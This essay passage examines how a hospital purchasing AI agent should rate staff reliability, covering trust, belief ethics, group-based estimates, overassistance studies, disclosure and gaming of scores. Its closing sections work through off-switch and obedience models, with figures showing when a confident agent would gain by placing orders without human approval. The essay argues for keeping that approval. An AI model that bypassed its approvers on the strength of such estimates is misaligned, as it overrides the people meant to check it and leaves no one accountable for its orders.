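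Marušić (2013) argues in *Promising against the Evidence* that such promises can be rational. When it is up to a person whether to do something, their reasons for doing it partly determine whether they can rationally believe they will. Ana can expect to answer by noon despite her record, because she is deciding what to do as well as forecasting it.

The agent can't decide for her, but it may be able to take her word. In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) imagine someone whose partner has betrayed their trust and promises not to do so again. That person could calculate from the partner's character and circumstances that the partner has a 60% chance of keeping the promise, or they could believe the partner. Marušić and White consider believing the partner a different kind of response, which the calculation rules out.

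Other philosophers separate trusting from predicting. Richard Holton argued in 1994 that to trust people is to rely on them from the participant stance, which includes being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down. In *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, Marušić instead treats reliance as an action and trust as a belief held from that stance. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, describes someone who arrives at work without keys and counts on a colleague who always comes in early. If the colleague is late that day, the person can be disappointed but not betrayed. On any of these views, an agent that only forecasts Ana's behaviour doesn't trust her in the full sense.

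In *Against Strawsonian Epistemology*, Kornblith rejects the contrast. When his wife says she will be late for dinner, he believes her without thinking about her record, but his belief still rests on decades of evidence that she is honest. He imagines a friend, Jerry, who is trustworthy about everything except his children, whose faults he never sees. Kornblith can discount what Jerry says about his children and remain his friend. Kornblith calls it foolhardy to ignore how greatly people differ in trustworthiness.

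He also discusses a case much like Ana's. Mary has often tried and failed to stop smoking, and now promises Ibrahim that she will. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that when someone who has made a promise is asked how likely they are to keep it, their first answer must be "You heard me!" Kornblith thinks this answer would give Ibrahim good reason to worry. Mary would do better to say why this time might be different, for example because making promises has helped her with other hard things.

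Kornblith's view fits Ana's case better, mainly because Marušić's argument covers only what is up to the person. If Ana missed the earlier deadlines because she kept putting off the agent's messages, she can decide to do better today. But if emergencies on the ward called her away, she can't prevent more of them by deciding to do better, and the agent doesn't insult her by predicting them.

The agent could ask her, "Is anything likely to get in the way?" She might answer that a colleague is covering for her from eleven, which the agent couldn't learn from her record. Asking also treats her as someone who can answer for herself, so both sides of the debate have a reason to recommend it.

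Ana could also promise less. Marušić dismisses promises merely to try, and in 3:AM's *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith* he gives the example of promising a loved one to try to be faithful. *Promising to Try* (2015) sets out the dilemma. If trying includes resisting temptation, the promise goes against the evidence as much as a promise to succeed would, and if it doesn't, the person has promised too little. But Ana's obstacle may be a patient rather than a temptation. If she promises "by noon, unless a patient needs me", she commits to everything that is up to her, and the agent learns what could go wrong.

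Ana's record is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as with Ben's four answers, the estimate depends heavily on the agent's starting assumption. If the agent starts with every rate equally likely, the chance that she keeps this promise is 1/7, or 14%. If it starts from her colleagues' rate of 85%, with the weight of 20 earlier promises, the chance is 17/25, or 68%. Both estimates are consistent with the evidence, so the agent can't decide how far to doubt her from the principle "believe what the evidence supports" alone.

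### Expecting, preparing and telling

Deciding whether to prepare for a missed deadline is separate from predicting one. Suppose a missing answer would do the hospital 10 units of harm, and asking Ben to keep a few minutes free at noon would prevent that harm but do 1 unit of its own. The backup is then worth arranging whenever the chance of a miss is above 10%. Ana's colleagues miss 15% of the deadlines they promise to meet, so the agent should arrange it no matter who made the promise, and arranging it for Ana expresses no special doubt about her.

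The agent's opinion of Ana matters only if the backup is expensive. If the backup costs 4, it is worth arranging only when the chance of a miss is above 40%. The agent would then skip the backup for a typical colleague, and its decision for Ana would depend on which of the two estimates it used.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether monitoring someone beyond a certain point rules out trusting them. A backup requires no monitoring. Ana can work undisturbed until noon, and if she answers in time, the backup will have taken only a few minutes of Ben's attention. Checking every ten minutes whether she has opened the message would be much harder to reconcile with accepting her promise.

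An agent that predicts a person's failure often doesn't need to share the prediction with other people. If it tells Ben, "Ana will probably miss the deadline again," it damages her standing with him. Ben can prepare just as well if the agent says, "Please keep a few minutes free at noon in case I need an answer." If it sends that message for every important deadline, he learns nothing about Ana from it.

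### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Some philosophers think that the agent's low opinion of Ana could wrong her even if the agent tells nobody and treats her well. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) define a doxastic wrong as one that a person commits against someone by what they believe about them, and not only by what they do before or after forming the belief.

In Basu and Schroeder's main example, a person with a long history of alcohol problems has been sober for eight months. At a reception, this person resists the temptation to drink, but a visiting speaker spills wine on them. Their spouse smells the wine when they get home and concludes that they are drinking again. The conclusion is reasonable enough, but it hurts. The spouse could apologise for not asking first, or for letting the suspicion show. Basu and Schroeder think neither apology would be enough if the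 spouse still held the belief.

Marušić and White identify a problem for the idea that a belief can wrong someone. A moral objection to a belief seems redundant if the evidence doesn't support the belief, because the believer already has enough reason to drop it. If the evidence does support it, the objection seems to be the wrong kind of reason for dropping it, because it has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

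Basu and Schroeder answer that the stronger the moral considerations against a belief, the more evidence the believer needs, a view called moral encroachment. The smell of wine might be enough evidence to conclude that someone had been near a drink, but not that they had relapsed. A belief that meets the higher standard wrongs nobody. On this view, the agent might wrong Ana by concluding after five missed deadlines that she doesn't keep her word, but perhaps not after fifty.

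Marušić and White look for the wrong in how people treat each other's reasons. They use a scene from *The Talented Mr. Ripley* that the philosopher Miranda Fricker had discussed. In another man's room, Marge finds a ring she gave her missing fiancé, and she shows it to her fiancé's father as evidence of foul play. He dismisses her suspicion as "female intuition", explaining why she has it when he should be answering her reasons for it.

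The agent could treat Ben the same way. Suppose Ben says an order is a mistake because the ward has closed six beds. The agent could just give his answer an 80% chance of being right, or it could check whether the beds have closed. Checking is more respectful and also more accurate, because the 80% is an average over all his answers and doesn't account for the reason he gave for this one.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that a belief can in itself wrong anyone. They change the example so that the spouse only raises the probability of a relapse from 0.1 to 0.8, without coming to believe it happened. The person with wine on their sleeve would have much the same objection and might still expect an apology. Yet moral encroachment concerns the evidence needed for outright belief, and it is hard to see how it could forbid someone to adjust a probability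 in response to relevant evidence. Enoch and Spectre conclude that the real wrongs are things connected with the belief, such as failing to look for more evidence, acting on the belief or expressing it.

Their example applies to reliability models because these models consist of probabilities. The agent can put the chance that Ana will miss her deadline at 86% and act on that without believing that she will miss it. If only outright beliefs could wrong people, the agent would be cleared merely because it held a probability instead of a belief, and Ana would be unlikely to accept that. Enoch and Spectre's view gives her more definite complaints, such as that the agent didn't ask her what went wrong or that it warned Ben about her. Their view is also more useful to the hospital, which can change what the agent does more easily than it can settle what counts as a belief.

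### Who would be doing the wrong

It is also unclear whether software can wrong a person by predicting their failures. Basu and Schroeder discuss the objection that people control their beliefs no more than a tornado controls its path, and that the owner of a wrecked house who feels wronged by the tornado is mistaken. Basu and Schroeder reply that people's interests and motives affect which questions they settle and how much evidence they demand for each answer. Tobacco companies, for example, demand stronger evidence that smoking causes cancer than that it doesn't.

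A program that counts missed deadlines is much like the tornado. An agent built on a language model is harder to classify. If Ana explains that she was treating a patient, the agent can revise its estimate and write her an apology. Whether it responds to reasons in the way that makes people accountable is unsettled.

The hospital can know who should answer to Ana without settling that question. People decided to collect the figures, set how low an estimate must fall before the agent acts on it, and chose whether managers could see the figures. If the wrongs are acts, as Enoch and Spectre hold, the hospital committed many of them. If beliefs can wrong people, a manager who reads "86% likely to miss the deadline" and decides that Ana is unreliable may wrong her, even if the agent believes nothing. An apology from the agent alone would do her little good if the hospital didn't change the settings.

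### Judging people by their group

The agent based its 68% estimate for Ana mostly on other people's promises. She might accept that because it helped her, but similar reasoning can count against someone.

Basu and Schroeder take an example from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. A member of an elite club in Washington mistook John Hope Franklin, a Black fellow member, for one of the staff. Nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, so the guess had good statistical support. If 19 of every 20 Black people in the building were staff, such a guess would be right 95% of the time, as often as Ana is. Most people still think the guess wronged Franklin. Basu and Schroeder explain this by moral encroachment, which lets them demand more evidence for this belief than for beliefs about the weather.

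The hospital might have a milder version of the problem. Suppose that permanent staff are right 85% of the time and temporary staff 60%, and that the agent gives these starting figures the weight of 20 earlier answers. If a temporary nurse gets her first ten answers right, the agent's estimate of her reliability rises to 73%. For a permanent colleague with the same record, it rises to 90%. The temporary nurse would need 34 right answers in a row from the start to reach the 85% her colleague started with.

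If the two groups differ this much, the method may well make the agent's predictions more accurate on average, so the nurse's complaint must be about more than accuracy. People often say they want to be treated as individuals, and philosophers disagree about what this requires. Benjamin Eidelson holds that it requires giving proper weight to what people have made of their own lives and respecting their capacity to choose for themselves. On that view, the nurse's ten answers deserve more weight than her type of contract.

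Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is more sceptical. Any prediction about a person relies on generalisations. Even one based on their own record assumes that people who were late before tend to be late again. On his view, treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available, which can include facts about their group. The agent could then use the nurse's contract as evidence, but not if it ignored more informative facts it could easily find, such as her ten years on the same ward.

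The hospital could satisfy both of them fairly well by giving everyone in the same job the same starting figure and adjusting it quickly based on each person's own answers. The agent would then accept a few more wrong answers from new temporary staff. This works only for starting figures that someone has entered. Lerman and Dover found that language models' decisions also varied with people's age, gender and religion, so the agent could still apply a group estimate that nobody gave it.

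### Help that nobody asked for

Ana may never see the agent's estimate of her reliability, but she will notice how it treats her. It might send her three reminders before noon, or explain to Ben how to read an order form he has used for years. Such condescension is disrespectful, whether or not it is disrespectful to believe that someone will fail.

AI models seem inclined to help too much. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a small language model played a student who wrote out its reasoning on a problem. A teacher, either a person or one of four larger models, saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message. In another version, the teacher first saw all the reasoning and whether the student got the answer right. Fifty people took part, 25 in each version, using 30 brain teasers.

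| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in while the student was working | 74% | 94% |
| Average share of the reasoning seen before stepping in | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right anyway | 37% | 72% |
| The same, when the teacher had seen the outcome | 40% | 0% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

The student would have got 24 of the 30 puzzles wrong without help, so the AI teachers often had a good reason to step in. Their timing is harder to defend, since they stepped in after seeing about a quarter of the student's reasoning. In a separate test, the researchers told the teachers to intervene only if truly necessary, but this made little difference.

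Once the models knew which students would succeed, they left those students alone, so part of their over-assistance came from not knowing who needed help. This weakens the objection to reliability models, because an agent with a good estimate of Ben's competence would have less reason to treat him as a beginner. However, an estimate is far less informative than knowing the outcome, and even when the models knew the outcome, they gave away too much. About half of their messages brought the student close to the solution, compared with 14% of people's messages.

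Across a larger set of mathematics, programming and brain-teaser problems, 25.5% of the models' interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. The students did not become reliably better at similar problems. Since they were simulated, the study doesn't show how real people learn from such help or feel about it.

If the agent offers Ben its own answer before he has thought about an order, his approval adds little to the agent's judgment. His record also becomes less informative, because some of the answers recorded as his came from the agent.

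A model may also give worse service to people it takes to be less able. In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara gave three language models factual questions with short descriptions of the person asking. The models were less accurate when the description suggested less education or weaker English, and one of them also refused to answer such people more often. Those models are old, so the hospital should test its own. It could send the agent the same question in polished and in clumsy English and compare the answers.

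Worse service of this kind could make a low estimate come true. If Chloe types short, misspelt messages from her van and gets vaguer directions as a result, she will arrive late more often, and the agent will lower its estimate of her.

### Ignoring known limits

An agent can also fail people by treating them as more capable than they are. Suppose it knows that Chloe could not lift a 40 kg box last month, but it sends her another because doubting her would be rude. This isn't respectful, because she may hurt her back. If it keeps sending Ana urgent questions on mornings when she is always busy, she gets the blame each time a ward runs short.

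Even Marušić and White, who defend the participant stance, say that the objective attitude isn't always objectionable. They imagine a scientist whose whole career rests on the research programme they are defending, and allow that it may be right to attribute the defence to reluctance to admit failure, without answering it. If Ben's own mistake caused an order and he then insisted that the order was correct, the agent could reasonably treat his insistence in a similar way, though it should still check the order.

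The estimate also matters to people outside the relationship between Ana and the agent, such as the patient who needs the dressings. Taking Ana at her word might be generous if only the agent had to wait, but here the patient would suffer if she missed the deadline. The more a delay would harm the patient, the weaker Ana's objection to a backup becomes.

Knowing a person's limit doesn't justify every response to it. The agent could stop offering Chloe heavy boxes, which would protect her back but reduce her income without her knowing why. Or it could use the same estimate and leave the choice to her, by telling her the weight before she accepts and offering to have a porter meet her at the door.

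## Telling people how the agent rates them

The agent can tell Chloe what a box weighs and let her decide whether to lift it. It could also tell her that it expects her to struggle with anything over 30 kg. Sharing a prediction with the person it describes can change what that person does. Chloe might correct the figure, take offence or buy a trolley, and the agent would then need to revise its estimate.

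Disclosure deals with some of the worries about secrecy. Chloe can no longer lose work because of an estimate she has never heard of. She can also negotiate better, because once the hospital tells her it knows how little she usually accepts for a night drive, it can no longer save money by knowing it. That is why this use fails the openness test described earlier. But Ana's objection to software that tracks her around the building doesn't depend on secrecy.

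Data protection law already requires the hospital to tell staff that it profiles them, so it has to decide only how much to tell them and how.

### A robot that explained its trust

In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people each play a search-and-rescue game with a simulated robot. Each pair had ten minutes to find six injured victims on a grid map and bring them to safety. The person and robot had to work together to rescue critically injured victims and remove large rocks. Only the robot could remove trees, and either could handle the other victims and obstacles alone. Players sent the robot preset messages, such as an offer to search a particular area.

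The robot scored each player's competence and willingness separately for searching, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims. Both scores started at 0, and each relevant act moved them up or down by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how important the task was and how much it required the player and robot to work together. The willingness score also allowed for people's presumed preference for easy tasks. The robot's trust in a player for a task was the sum of the two scores, kept between −1 and 1. Before relying on the player, the robot checked that sum against a threshold and checked its own confidence, which grew when several observations agreed.

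Lying about the location of a critically injured victim lowered a player's willingness and competence scores by 0.4 each, and lying about a mildly injured one lowered each by 0.2. Leaving preferences aside, a player who began with the more serious lie would fall to −0.8 and need four small good acts on each score to get back to zero. Lowering willingness after a lie makes sense, but lowering competence is odd, since someone who lies about a victim may still be able to carry one. The robot also treated any false report of a critical victim as a lie, and one of its messages began "Since you lied about finding a critical victim". A player who had clicked the wrong button would have got the same message. Ben would be better off hearing nothing from the purchasing agent than being accused of lying because he had misread a stock list.

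The players fell into six groups, which differed in what the robot told them about its trust:

| What the player saw | Trust in the robot (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Robot's competence score for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages only | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Short explanations in the chat when trust changed | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Live coloured bars with an emoticon, unexplained | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.80 |
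| Live charts with explanations | 4.24 | 4.31 | No clear difference |
| Three long written summaries | 4.09 | 4.51 | No clear difference |
| Occasional charts with explanations | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

"No clear difference" means no statistically significant difference from the group with ordinary messages.

All four versions with explanations raised both trust and satisfaction, while the graphic alone raised neither. The evidence against the graphic is weaker than the evidence for the explanations. The graphic did not do significantly worse than the explained versions, and with about 20 players per group, a true effect of half a standard deviation would reach significance only about a third of the time. The satisfaction questionnaire was also designed to measure how people feel about explanations, which puts a group that received none at a disadvantage.

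Every player heard a short account of the trust model before the game, so even those who got only ordinary messages knew the robot was rating them. The experiment therefore compares ways of showing people a rating and doesn't test what happens when people learn they had been rated in secret.

The study's most serious limitation is that few players learned that the robot distrusted them. Centeio Jorge and colleagues report that its trust stayed high in all the groups. They also point out that a different student built each way of communicating, so the study can't show whether timing, charts or text made the difference. Most players were aged 18 to 24 with a background in computer science. Each played a single mission, whereas Ben would read about himself for months, and some of it would be unflattering.

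The higher competence scores in three of the groups are harder to interpret. Players may have tried harder, or they may have used the robot's messages to work out what it rewarded. The robot raised its trust in a player who announced a search or asked for help with an obstacle, so players could gain some trust by sending messages. The groups did not differ significantly in how much players worked jointly with the robot or how often they followed its suggestions.

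### Being trusted and being checked

In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that openly relying on people can make them more reliable, because most people want others to think well of them. If Ana sees that someone has left an urgent question to her because they expect a good answer, keeping that person's good opinion gives her another reason to answer. She doesn't have to be especially virtuous for this to work. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), Pettit includes this effect in his account of trust in the full sense, in which people show that they are relying on someone and expect this to give that person more reason to prove reliable. He doubts that people who know each other only through the Internet have good grounds for that expectation.

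It is even less clear that the argument applies to software. Ana may not care what a purchasing agent expects of her, though she may care what Ben thinks if he sees the message. And if the agent's good opinion does motivate her, a bad one could demotivate her, because she would have no good opinion left to protect.

Economists have studied a related case, in which an employer shows distrust by imposing a minimum. In Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's 2006 experiment, a worker had 120 points and could give any number of them to an employer, who received double. Before the worker chose, the employer could require at least 10. Workers gave 23 points on average when the employer set no minimum and 17.5 when the employer set one, so employers who set a minimum received 35 points instead of 46. A minimum of 5 reduced the average gift by about half, but a minimum of 20 hardly changed it, because the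 required points made up for most of what the workers held back.

*The Hidden Costs of Control*, FORRT's entry on this experiment in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, from 2012, with a mixed outcome. That study largely confirmed that control has hidden costs. But *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reports that later work found these costs don't always outweigh the benefits of control, and that they disappear when people consider the monitoring legitimate.

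Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also ran their own experiment, in which 244 people earned points by dragging sliders to an exact midpoint. In some rounds they had to place a minimum number correctly (4, 13 or 26, depending on the group) to earn anything. For some people, another participant acting as the employer decided whether the minimum applied, and for the others an algorithm decided. People performed better when a human imposed the minimum, even the highest one, but the minimum made no difference when the algorithm imposed it. However, people were afterwards less likely to entrust any money to a human who had imposed the minimum on them. The purchasing agent's checks might likewise cause less resentment than a manager's, and have less effect. The comparison is loose, because the algorithm chose at random and didn't rate anyone.

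The evidence on ratings is less reassuring. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity and told them that either people or an AI system would judge the messages. Volunteers who cared less about the cause spent 11 to 14% less time writing when told that AI would be the judge, while there was no detectable effect on the more committed ones. The drop in effort seems to have come mainly from doubt that AI could recognise a good message, and telling volunteers that it would apply human criteria didn't help.

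A week later, the volunteers learned how their messages had done and could write a campaign slogan without pay. Among those who had scored below the median, people judged by the AI put less effort into the slogan than people judged by humans, but the difference was statistically significant only for those who had not received performance pay for the first task. Among those who got good news, effort did not differ significantly between the two groups.

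This is fairly close to the agent telling Ben that he gets a fifth of his answers wrong. But whether a fundraising message is moving is partly a matter of taste, whereas the agent can show Ben that the ward had opened six beds. If people are discouraged because they doubt the judge, showing Ben the cases should help more than assuring him that the method is fair.

### Playing to the score

People who know how a rating works can change it without changing how reliable they are. Some users of Electric Elves manipulated its auctions for choosing speakers to avoid having to present. Hospital staff could have a similar incentive, because the agent sends more questions to people with high accuracy scores. If the score affects only how much extra work he gets, Ben might benefit from appearing to know little about bed equipment.

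If Ben's manager sees the score, the incentive reverses. Ben is right 90% of the time about routine supplies and 60% of the time about bed equipment, which gives him 80% overall, so he can raise his score to 90% by no longer answering questions about beds. That wouldn't always be bad, since the agent alone is right more often than he is on those questions, but it does harm when only Ben knows the answer. Scoring each subject separately would remove the benefit of avoiding questions about beds, and the agent could record "I don't know" as a useful answer instead of a failure.

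The hospital could try to prevent gaming by keeping the scoring method secret, but that would bring back the original worry about secrecy, and staff would probably work out much of the method from the questions they received. It is better to score something as hard to fake as to do. Ben can reply quickly without reading the question, but he can't easily make a mistaken order turn out to be right. Even then, work the agent doesn't measure can get worse, as it did in experiments that Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite.

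A score can also change because the agent has changed. Users of Electric Elves felt uneasy when their agents learned something and began to behave differently without warning, even if the new behaviour was sensible, so the researchers let users set constraints that the agents' learning could not override. Advance notice would also reduce some of the unease. If the agent wrote to Ben on Friday, "From Monday I'll also ask Ana about bed equipment," he would have the weekend to object and wouldn't first learn of the change from Ana.

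### Records that people can correct

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, spent much of her career on what she called "scrutable" user models. People can find out what such a model holds about them, what evidence it is based on and how it affects the program, and can then act on what they learn. Her systems stored the evidence and calculated a value only when a program needed one. They stored a user's correction as further evidence, which a program could give more or less weight. If Ben insisted that he knows about bed equipment, such a system would add his claim to the evidence without erasing his wrong answers.

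Showing people how a system rates them has been most common in education, where the ratings are called "open learner models". Mr Collins, a program from the 1990s that taught Portuguese pronouns, showed students its confidence in their knowledge next to their own confidence ratings. When the two differed, a student could dispute the program's rating or ask for a test question to settle the disagreement.

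The evidence that this helps is encouraging but uneven. In 2017 Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven published two classroom experiments with 302 pupils learning to solve equations. Some of the pupils could see a program's estimates of their skills and got help judging those skills themselves. In the smaller experiment, these pupils learned more. In the larger one, they learned more only if they also shared control over which problem came next. The estimates seem to have been most useful to pupils who could act on them.

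Ben could act on his rating. He can't tell which of his answers are wrong, but the agent could show him. If he learned that most of his mistakes came from an out-of-date stock list, he could stop using it. That would help him and the ward more than a well-calibrated estimate of how often the list misleads him.

AI assistants offer a simpler kind of control. ChatGPT lets users read and delete the memories it has saved about them, and Claude keeps a summary that users can edit. These records may be incomplete. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations too, so the saved memories no longer included everything that could affect an answer. Also, only the person who uses the assistant has these controls. If Ben's manager has an assistant that keeps notes about Ben, the manager can correct them, but Ben can't even read them.

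### What Ben should see

An entry with only "Ben: 80%" would repeat the weakest version in the Delft experiment. A more useful entry would be: "Bed equipment: 12 of 20 answers right since September. I also ask Ana." It should link to the eight wrong answers and include, for each, the wording of the question and how the agent found out the answer was wrong. It should also show the uncertainty, since 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

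Ben could contest such an entry by arguing that his answer was right, that it was wrong for a reason outside his control, or that the agent is drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct record. Suppose he has given only four answers, two of which the agent counted as wrong, and he shows that one of those two was right and that the missing gloves were in a storeroom. If the agent started by treating every accuracy as equally likely, its estimate rises from 50% to 67%. If it started from the staff average of 85% and gave that average the weight of 20 answers, its estimate rises from 79% to 83%. The right to correct the record therefore matters most where the agent relies heavily on a few observations.

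Ben will probably challenge only the mistakes that count against him, which might worry the hospital, but his record can still become more accurate. Suppose he answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and the agent misrecords one in ten of his right answers and one in ten of his wrong ones. It marks eight right answers as wrong and two wrong answers as right, so his record shows 74 right. If he gets all eight corrected and doesn't mention the other two, it shows 82, which is closer to the true 80. This assumes that he has to support each correction with evidence, and that someone other than the agent decides disputed cases.

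Correcting the table may not be enough if the agent also reads Ben's old messages. If he apologised for an order that later turned out to be right, the correction should appear wherever the apology does, or the agent may keep treating him as careless.

Ben also needs to hear about mistakes in a form he can use. From "The ward had opened six beds, so the double order was right," he learns what to check next time, and the agent can send it the same day. He would learn much less from a monthly message that he is 60% accurate on beds, and it may discourage him, if the volunteers are any guide. The agent could therefore report individual cases as they arise and show the score only when he looks for it. The score still has to be available to him because it affects which questions he gets.

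Ana and Chloe need less. Ana's entry would consist of her reply times, which she can check against her outbox, and she might add that she reads messages after five. Chloe should see the record the agent uses to decide which jobs to offer her, with each past offer, its fee and hours, and her answer. She should also be able to add that she would drive at night for €80.

### What colleagues should see

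Most of the information that helps Ben would harm him if his colleagues saw it. They could not correct his mistakes for him, and they might stop asking him about things he knows well. A public ranking would also make Pettit's mechanism work against the people at the bottom, because they would have no good opinion left to protect.

In a small office, even an average can reveal a colleague's rating. Suppose the agent shows Ben that he is right 80% of the time and the purchasing office as a whole is right 87.5% of the time. If Ana is the only other person who answers questions, and she answers as many as he does, Ben can work out that her figure is 95%. Ana can work out Ben's lower figure in the same way. The agent should compare people with an average only when the group is large enough to hide individual figures.

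Colleagues sometimes need to know that an answer is doubtful. If Ana takes over an order for a special mattress at the weekend, she should know that nobody has confirmed the size. The agent can tell her this without adding that the size came from Ben or that he is often wrong about beds.

The hospital can go further and require a second answer for any order of bed equipment, whoever gave the first. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports an experiment in which the hidden costs of control were smaller when a restriction applied to everybody in advance than when it targeted one person. A general rule wastes some effort. If the office gets ten questions about beds a week and Ben answers half of them, he will have to check five of Ana's answers, most of which were already right. That is little enough work to be worth doing to avoid singling Ben out. If there were hundreds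 of questions a week, the hospital might reasonably check only Ben's answers, but it should tell him so itself before he hears it from Ana.

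## Whether an unreliable person keeps the right to decide

Ben's answers about bed equipment are right only 60% of the time, but he is still one of the two people who can approve a large order. So far, the agent has used its estimates of him to decide when to ask, how to word a question and when to check his answer with Ana. It could also use them to justify placing an order without him when it expects him to decide wrongly.

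Only this last use takes a decision away from him. When Ben answers a question about gloves, the agent can treat his answer as evidence and weigh it by his record. But his refusal to approve an order is a final decision, and deference means leaving that decision to him and abiding by it, even if the agent expects it to be a mistake.

The line is less clear when two people share the same authority. The agent can reasonably send an order for beds to Ana because she knows more about them, which strengthens the check. Choosing Ben because he is lenient would weaken it. But if the agent sends Ana every order for six months, Ben has lost a role that the hospital gave him, even though nobody decided to take it away. The hospital should at least see how the agent divides approvals between them.

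### What a chance to say no is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot works for a person but is unsure what an action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to place a large order worth 10 to the hospital if it is sound and −20 if it is a mistake, and the agent is 80% sure it is sound. Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A perfect judge would allow the order if it was sound and stop it otherwise, so deferring to one is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the judge errs at a rate e on sound and mistaken orders alike, deferring is worth 8 − 12e. Deferring to Ana, who errs 5% of the time, is therefore worth 7.4, and deferring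 to Ben, who errs 20% of the time, is worth 5.6. Deferring is no better than acting alone once e reaches 1/3.

That limit depends on how confident the agent is that the order is sound. If that confidence is p, asking is no longer worthwhile when the judge's error rate exceeds 20(1 − p) / [10p + 20(1 − p)].

| Agent's confidence | Act alone | Ask Ana | Ask Ben | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
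|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 2% |

At 99%, the calculation favors bypassing even Ana. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot with no doubt gains nothing by deferring, and does worse by deferring unless the person never errs. Deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than acting alone, however confident the robot is.

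Deferring pays because a sensible person is more likely to stop a bad action than a good one. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A person who decides by tossing a coin has an s of zero. In the example, asking that person is worth 2, halfway between the value of acting and the value of doing nothing.

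A single error rate can therefore mislead. Someone who approves everything is wrong about 20% of these orders, the same rate as Ben, but asking that person is worth 4, the same as acting alone. An approver who doesn't read the orders will miss a disastrous one as easily as a trivial one, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls that assumption typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of error.

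Developers could try to make an agent defer more by making it less sure of itself. But in simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt did more harm as the number of options grew. In the model, the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants, so an agent with other sources may have less reason to defer.

### Disobedience with a wrong picture of the person

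*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to infer a person's preferences from her orders. In each round she gives an order, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks would suit her better. If she sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is right, a robot that acts on its best estimate does better on average than one that always obeys. Eventually it obeys only the orders that are best for her. Its potential advantage over always obeying is larger when the person is erratic, but it learns more slowly because her orders carry less information about what she wants.

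Milli and colleagues also consider robots whose model is wrong, starting with one that misjudges how erratic the person is. This error doesn't change what the robot does if it simply looks for the preferences that make her orders most probable. Combining her orders with its own prior expectations is the best method when the model is right, but a robot that does this while thinking she is more erratic than she is will give her orders too little weight and keep to its expectations. A low estimate of Ben's reliability could similarly lead the purchasing agent to ignore him just when he is telling it something new.

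It is worse if the agent doesn't know about something the person cares about. Suppose the agent compares glove suppliers on price and speed. One is the cheapest and fastest, another is the most expensive and slowest, and Ana keeps choosing a third that is in the middle on both. No sensible weighting of price and speed makes her choice the best, so the agent concludes that she is making mistakes. But she has noticed that the cheap gloves tear. In the simulations, robots that lacked such information obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant factors as well as the relevant ones obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

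Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing a consideration. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any preferences it can represent would make each order, taken separately, the best choice. If it often finds none, it should suspect its model and keep obeying. This improved results when the robot was missing information and did not worsen them otherwise. The simulations used equations to represent people, so the results show how such errors can arise but not how often they would in an office. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

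### Authority that doesn't depend on accuracy

On the calculation alone, Ben keeps the right to decide only while his error rate is low enough. One objection is that the agent supplies the numbers, so an overconfident agent, which most needs correction, is the least likely to ask for it. If the agent is 99% sure of orders that are sound only 80% of the time, it will bypass both approvers, and the hospital will get 4 per order instead of 5.6 with Ben or 7.4 with Ana.

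Its view of Ben may also be skewed if, like the lost robot, it scores people's answers against its own opinion. This can happen even if it doesn't want more power.

Another argument is that people are entitled to make their own mistakes. Chloe may turn down a night delivery even if the agent correctly predicts that she would be glad of the money, because the sleep and the money are hers. This argument hardly applies to Ben, who has no personal right to waste the hospital's budget. His authority comes from his job, and the hospital can withdraw it.

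Accountability is a better argument for letting Ben keep the right to decide. As long as every large order needs approval from Ana or Ben, a ward that receives the wrong beds knows whom to ask. If the agent could skip an approver whenever its estimate of their reliability fell below some threshold, nobody would know in advance who was going to decide an order. Ben could not answer for orders he had never seen, and the agent could not answer for them the way an employee can.

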